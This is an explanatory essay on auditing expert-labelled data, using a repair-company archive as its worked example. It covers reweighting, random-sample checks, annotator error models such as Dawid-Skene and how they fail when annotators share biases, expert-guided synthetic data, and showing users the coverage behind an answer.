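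Retraining a model once for every contributor takes a lot of computing if there are thousands of them. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents a shortcut for public leaderboards, which rank language models by people's votes. The program estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes and then recalculates the ranking exactly. On Chatbot Arena, removing 0.003% of the votes changed which model ranked first. The program checked about 50,000 votes in less than three minutes on a personal computer, although it can miss some sets of votes that would change the result. An auditor could add up the estimated influence of each contributor's records to decide whom to leave out first.

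The influential votes may still be right after such a result, because a few votes will always decide between two models that are nearly tied. A stable result can also come from flawed data. In the repair archive, an auditor would have to remove 99 records of cause A, or 35% of the archive, before B became the more common cause. The archive is very robust by this test, but the adviser is wrong in 55% of jobs because some records were never written.

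### Checking a random sample of jobs

Last, the auditor must find the true cause in a random sample of jobs, drawn from the full list rather than from the archive. In a sample of 100, about 72 would be jobs that nobody had written up. The margin of error for cause A's share would be about 10 percentage points, small enough to tell 45% from 67.5%.

Old jobs can be hard to reconstruct, especially if the technician threw away the faulty part, so it may be easier to pick upcoming jobs at random and keep the parts for inspection. Several experts should then judge each job without seeing one another's answers or the adviser's suggestion. If three of the ten technicians judge each of the 100 jobs, each technician judges 30, and any two share about seven jobs.

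Studies disagree on whether to spend a fixed budget on more cases or on more ratings of each case. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that comparisons of two AI models could be more reproducible with fewer cases and as many as 100 ratings for each. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that one rating per case gave more stable rankings than two ratings for each of half as many cases. The second study had only three ratings per case, so it could not test very large panels.

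Whether to check more jobs or collect more judgments per job probably depends on the purpose of the check. To estimate how often cause A occurs, the auditor should check more jobs, because whether a sensor is worn doesn't depend on who inspects it. To find out how the technicians differ, or to split their disagreement into parts as in the HealthBench analysis, the auditor needs several judgments of the same jobs. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports that when the analysis accounted for each rater's behaviour across cases, the best number of raters per case rose from 9 to 20 for one dataset of toxic comments and from 40 to 100 for another dataset.

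### Reweighting the records

If the audit shows that some people record a smaller share of their jobs than others, the developer can give their records more weight. The usual weight is one divided by the chance that a job entered the archive. The careful pair recorded every job, so each of their records gets a weight of 1. Their colleagues recorded one job in ten, so each of theirs gets a weight of 10:

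| | Records of A | Records of B | Weight | Weighted A | Weighted B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful pair | 160 | 40 | 1 | 160 | 40 |
| Other eight | 29 | 51 | 10 | 290 | 510 |
| All ten | 189 | 91 | | 450 | 550 |

Cause A's share falls from 67.5% to 45%, which is correct, and the adviser now answers B. The cost is a loss of precision, because 80 records now represent 800 jobs. A standard formula gives the number of equally weighted records that would be about as informative:

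effective sample = (Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (200 × 1² + 80 × 10²) = 1,000,000 / 8,200 ≈ 122.

The archive's 280 records therefore give an estimate about as precise as 122 records would. The margin of error grows from about 5.5 percentage points to nearly 9, though the estimate is now centred on the right value.

The correction assumes that the eight colleagues' records are a random sample of their own jobs. But people who rarely write up their jobs may choose the ones that surprised them. If they were twice as likely to record an A job as a B job, their 29 and 51 records would mean that A caused only about 34% of the company's faults. If they were twice as likely to record a B job, A would have caused about 59%, and the original adviser would have been right to prefer it. The archive would be the same in both cases, so only the random sample of jobs can show which is closer to the truth.

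Weighting also cannot fill an empty cell in the coverage table, because there are no records to weight. For the older southern machines on the day shift, six records by one technician would stand for 60 jobs, so weighting would give that technician's habits more influence.

Weighting does not correct wrong labels. Suppose again that the careful pair had misrecorded 10 of their B jobs as A. The weighted total for A would be 170 + 290 = 460, or 46% rather than 45%. The error is small only because the pair's records have a low weight. If their eight colleagues had misrecorded 10 B jobs as A instead, the weighted total for A would be 160 + 390 = 550, or 55%, and the adviser would go back to recommending A.

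The random sample offers another way to correct the archive. Suppose an adviser that takes the site and machine into account names A for 70% of all 1,000 jobs. It names A for 72 of the 100 checked jobs, but the experts find A in only 46. The adviser overstates A by 26 points in this sample, so the corrected estimate is 70 − 26 = 44%. This method, called *prediction-powered inference*, works even if nobody knows why the adviser is biased.

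The correction's precision depends mainly on the number of checked jobs. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that when this kind of correction removes all the bias during training, extra cheap labels cannot reduce the random error below a floor set by the number of trusted labels, unless the cheap labels track the trusted ones perfectly. The paper proposes tolerating some bias in exchange for less random error, and reports better results with language models when human labels were scarce. Its cheap labels came from AI models, but the same trade-off would apply to labels from a few prolific technicians.

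### Estimating each annotator's errors

Developers often want to estimate each expert's reliability without knowing the true answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method for this while working on errors in patient records. It gives each annotator an error table, which lists how often that person gives each answer for each possible true answer. Because the tables and the true answers are both unknown, a program uses the current tables to estimate the probability of each answer for every case, then uses those probabilities to update the tables. It repeats these steps until the estimates barely change.

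Suppose technicians P, Q and R all judge the same 100 jobs, in which causes A and B are equally common, and none of them favours either cause. All three agree on 45 jobs. P disagrees with the other two on 13, Q on 21 and R on 21.

A program might start with majority votes, which P matches in 87 jobs and Q and R match in 79 each. As the two steps repeat, the estimates settle at 90% accuracy for P and 70% each for Q and R. P's estimate is higher because Q and R agree with P more often (66 jobs each) than with each other (58 jobs).

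These estimates change the 13 jobs where P stands alone. P is right and both colleagues are wrong with probability 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.081. P is wrong and both colleagues are right with probability 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.049. The chance that P is right is therefore

0.081 / (0.081 + 0.049) = 62%,

so the program overrules the majority. Its final answer then matches P's in all 100 jobs. That is reasonable if the accuracy estimates are right, but it means that a correction involving three experts has put one of them in charge of every label.

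The method makes the strong assumption, explained in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021), that annotators' errors are independent once the true answer is known. Suppose that P is still right 90% of the time and that Q and R are each right 70% of the time, but Q and R always make the same mistakes because they share the habit of writing down the part they replaced first. Q and R then agree on all 100 jobs, while P agrees with them on only 66. The program will estimate that Q and R are never wrong and that P is right 66% of the time, so it will accept all 30 shared mistakes as correct.

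Adding more reviewers with the same habit would make this worse. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) prove in *JABER* that methods assuming independent judgments can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label when annotators share a lasting bias. If a program treats each reviewer as right 80% of the time, each approval multiplies the odds in favour of a label by four, so five approvals turn even odds into 1,024 to 1. But if the reviewers would have approved the label whether or not it was right, their approvals provide no information.

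Yang and colleagues show that asking a reviewer for a new label can sometimes reveal an error that repeated approvals of the existing label cannot. Their system allows for two possibilities, that the label is right or that a shared bias favours it. In simulations where repeated reviews were unreliable, it reduced the combined cost of checks and mistakes by an average of 4.65% compared with a system that tracked the two possibilities separately. The gain is modest, and the theory assumes that the program starts with an accurate model of the biases. For a repair, it may be better to open the part and inspect it directly.

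The Dawid and Skene method also needs overlap, and *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends it for annotators who label the same items. Each job in the repair archive has only one author, so there is nothing to compare. *CROWDLAB* (2022) describes treating a trained model as an extra annotator that has labelled every case. This could help, but in the archive the model would have learned mostly from the careful pair, so its labels would tend to match theirs.

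Even with some overlap, the method may underestimate the skill of experts who get the hardest cases, because it assumes that an annotator's chance of error depends only on the true answer. A later model called GLAD also estimates each case's difficulty, but only from the annotators' answers.

Selecting annotators by learnability, which Sylolypavan and colleagues tried in Glasgow, favors experts whose judgments are predictable. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) lists agreement with other annotators and comparison with trusted answers as other ways to rate annotators. Agreement, like the Dawid and Skene method, is unreliable when annotators share a mistake. Trusted answers avoid this problem if they come from a source that doesn't share the mistake, such as the parts kept from the random sample.

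### Generating cases with experts' help

When a group has few records, developers sometimes add synthetic ones. Bhattacharya and colleagues tested whether domain experts could improve this process. They recruited 35 healthcare workers online, including doctors, nurses and medical researchers, to improve a model that predicted type 2 diabetes. The model used a dataset of 4,303 patient records and was 93% accurate.

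Participants first saw which kinds of patients had few records and how well the model did on them. They then chose the groups and value ranges for which a program should generate new patient records. Finally, they corrected or deleted implausible records and retrained the model. They had up to 30 minutes and could repeat the process.

Of the 35 participants, 24 raised the model's accuracy, by 2.1% on average, and nobody lowered it. The average gain across all 35 was about 1.4%, compared with 0.86% for a program that generated data without expert advice. Representation also improved for 31 participants, though only by about 4% on average. Participants with more than five years' experience of treating diabetes did better than the others on representation, but not on accuracy.

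Expert editing seems to have been important, since participants who improved accuracy had changed diagnostic measures, such as blood test results, over 28% more than the others. When participants asked for many synthetic patients based on a few real ones, the results contained more outliers and abnormal records. The finished datasets had fewer outliers overall, but their variables were more strongly correlated, which lowered the overall quality score.

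This is encouraging evidence for filling moderate gaps, but overall accuracy can rise without much benefit to the smallest groups. Synthetic data also does little for annotator coverage. If a program generated 60 repair records from the six records about older southern machines, all 60 would reflect one technician's experience. An expert who corrected them could help by adding a second person's views, but nobody would have examined another machine. The doctors who trained Watson for Oncology also invented patients, and the result still depended on their beliefs.

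### Getting records from more people

New records from under-represented people are usually a better remedy. *From Scarcity to Scale* recommends targeted recruitment for the Pashto dataset, because more hours from the same speakers would not make the voices more diverse. It does not test the recommendation. The best evidence in the cases above comes from Western Australia, where experts brought thousands of existing iNaturalist photographs up to research grade.

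The coverage table shows whom to ask first. For the repair company, the obvious candidates are the people who work on older machines in the south, especially at night. The weighted archive would also be more precise if the eight colleagues recorded more of their jobs. Recording one job in five instead of one in ten would add 80 records, reduce the weight of each of their records to 5, and raise the effective sample from 122 to 238.

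Selecting jobs at random might work better still. The company's software could pick one job in five and require a full record from whoever handled it. For every 1,000 jobs, that would produce 200 equally weighted records, whereas the present 280 records are worth only 122 equally weighted ones. Technicians also couldn't choose to write up only the interesting jobs. The careful technicians would each write about 20 records instead of 100, and their colleagues about 20 instead of 10. The company could keep voluntary notes for technicians to search but leave them out of its counts.

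People need time to write these records. No study found here tested paid documentation time for technicians. The closest evidence concerns payments to doctors for particular kinds of care, and it is mixed:

- *An interrupted time-series analysis of the effects of withdrawal of financial incentives* cites earlier research in which documented quality of care fell after payments stopped. The fall was larger where clinicians had to enter the information themselves than where software recorded it. But the study's own outcome, how often Scottish doctors recorded an irregular heartbeat as resolved, did not fall substantially.
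- *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* cites a trial on alcohol screening in which the benefit of training and support lasted nine months, while the benefit of payments did not.
- *Impact of financial incentives on alcohol intervention delivery in primary care* found little recorded activity with or without payment. One scheme paid just £2.38 for each new patient screened, which may have been too little to matter.

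If technicians were paid for the time they spend on randomly selected jobs, they would gain nothing by choosing a particular cause. Training and a short form might help as much as the money.

### Showing users how many experts stand behind an answer

Some gaps will remain, so the adviser should show them to users. When a technician at the southern plant asks about an older machine, the answer could include a note such as "This answer is based on six records, all by one technician. One in fifteen jobs on these machines was recorded." This is more informative than a list of tickets because it also shows how much work went unrecorded.

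A technician who reads that 189 records support cause A may trust the answer more, without knowing that two people wrote 160 of them. A count of authors could also mislead if the authors all learned the same habit, so the adviser should not present it as the number of independent opinions.

No one appears to have directly tested whether such a line improves decisions. Bhattacharya and colleagues displayed coverage and accuracy for each group of patients, and participants trusted the system more after working with it. But those participants were correcting the data, while a technician with a stopped machine only wants to know what to do. A warning about thin evidence should also sometimes make people trust the advice less.

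A company could test the line by giving all technicians the same mix of right and wrong advice and showing the line to a random half of them. The line would be worth keeping if the technicians who saw it rejected more of the wrong advice without rejecting more of the right advice.
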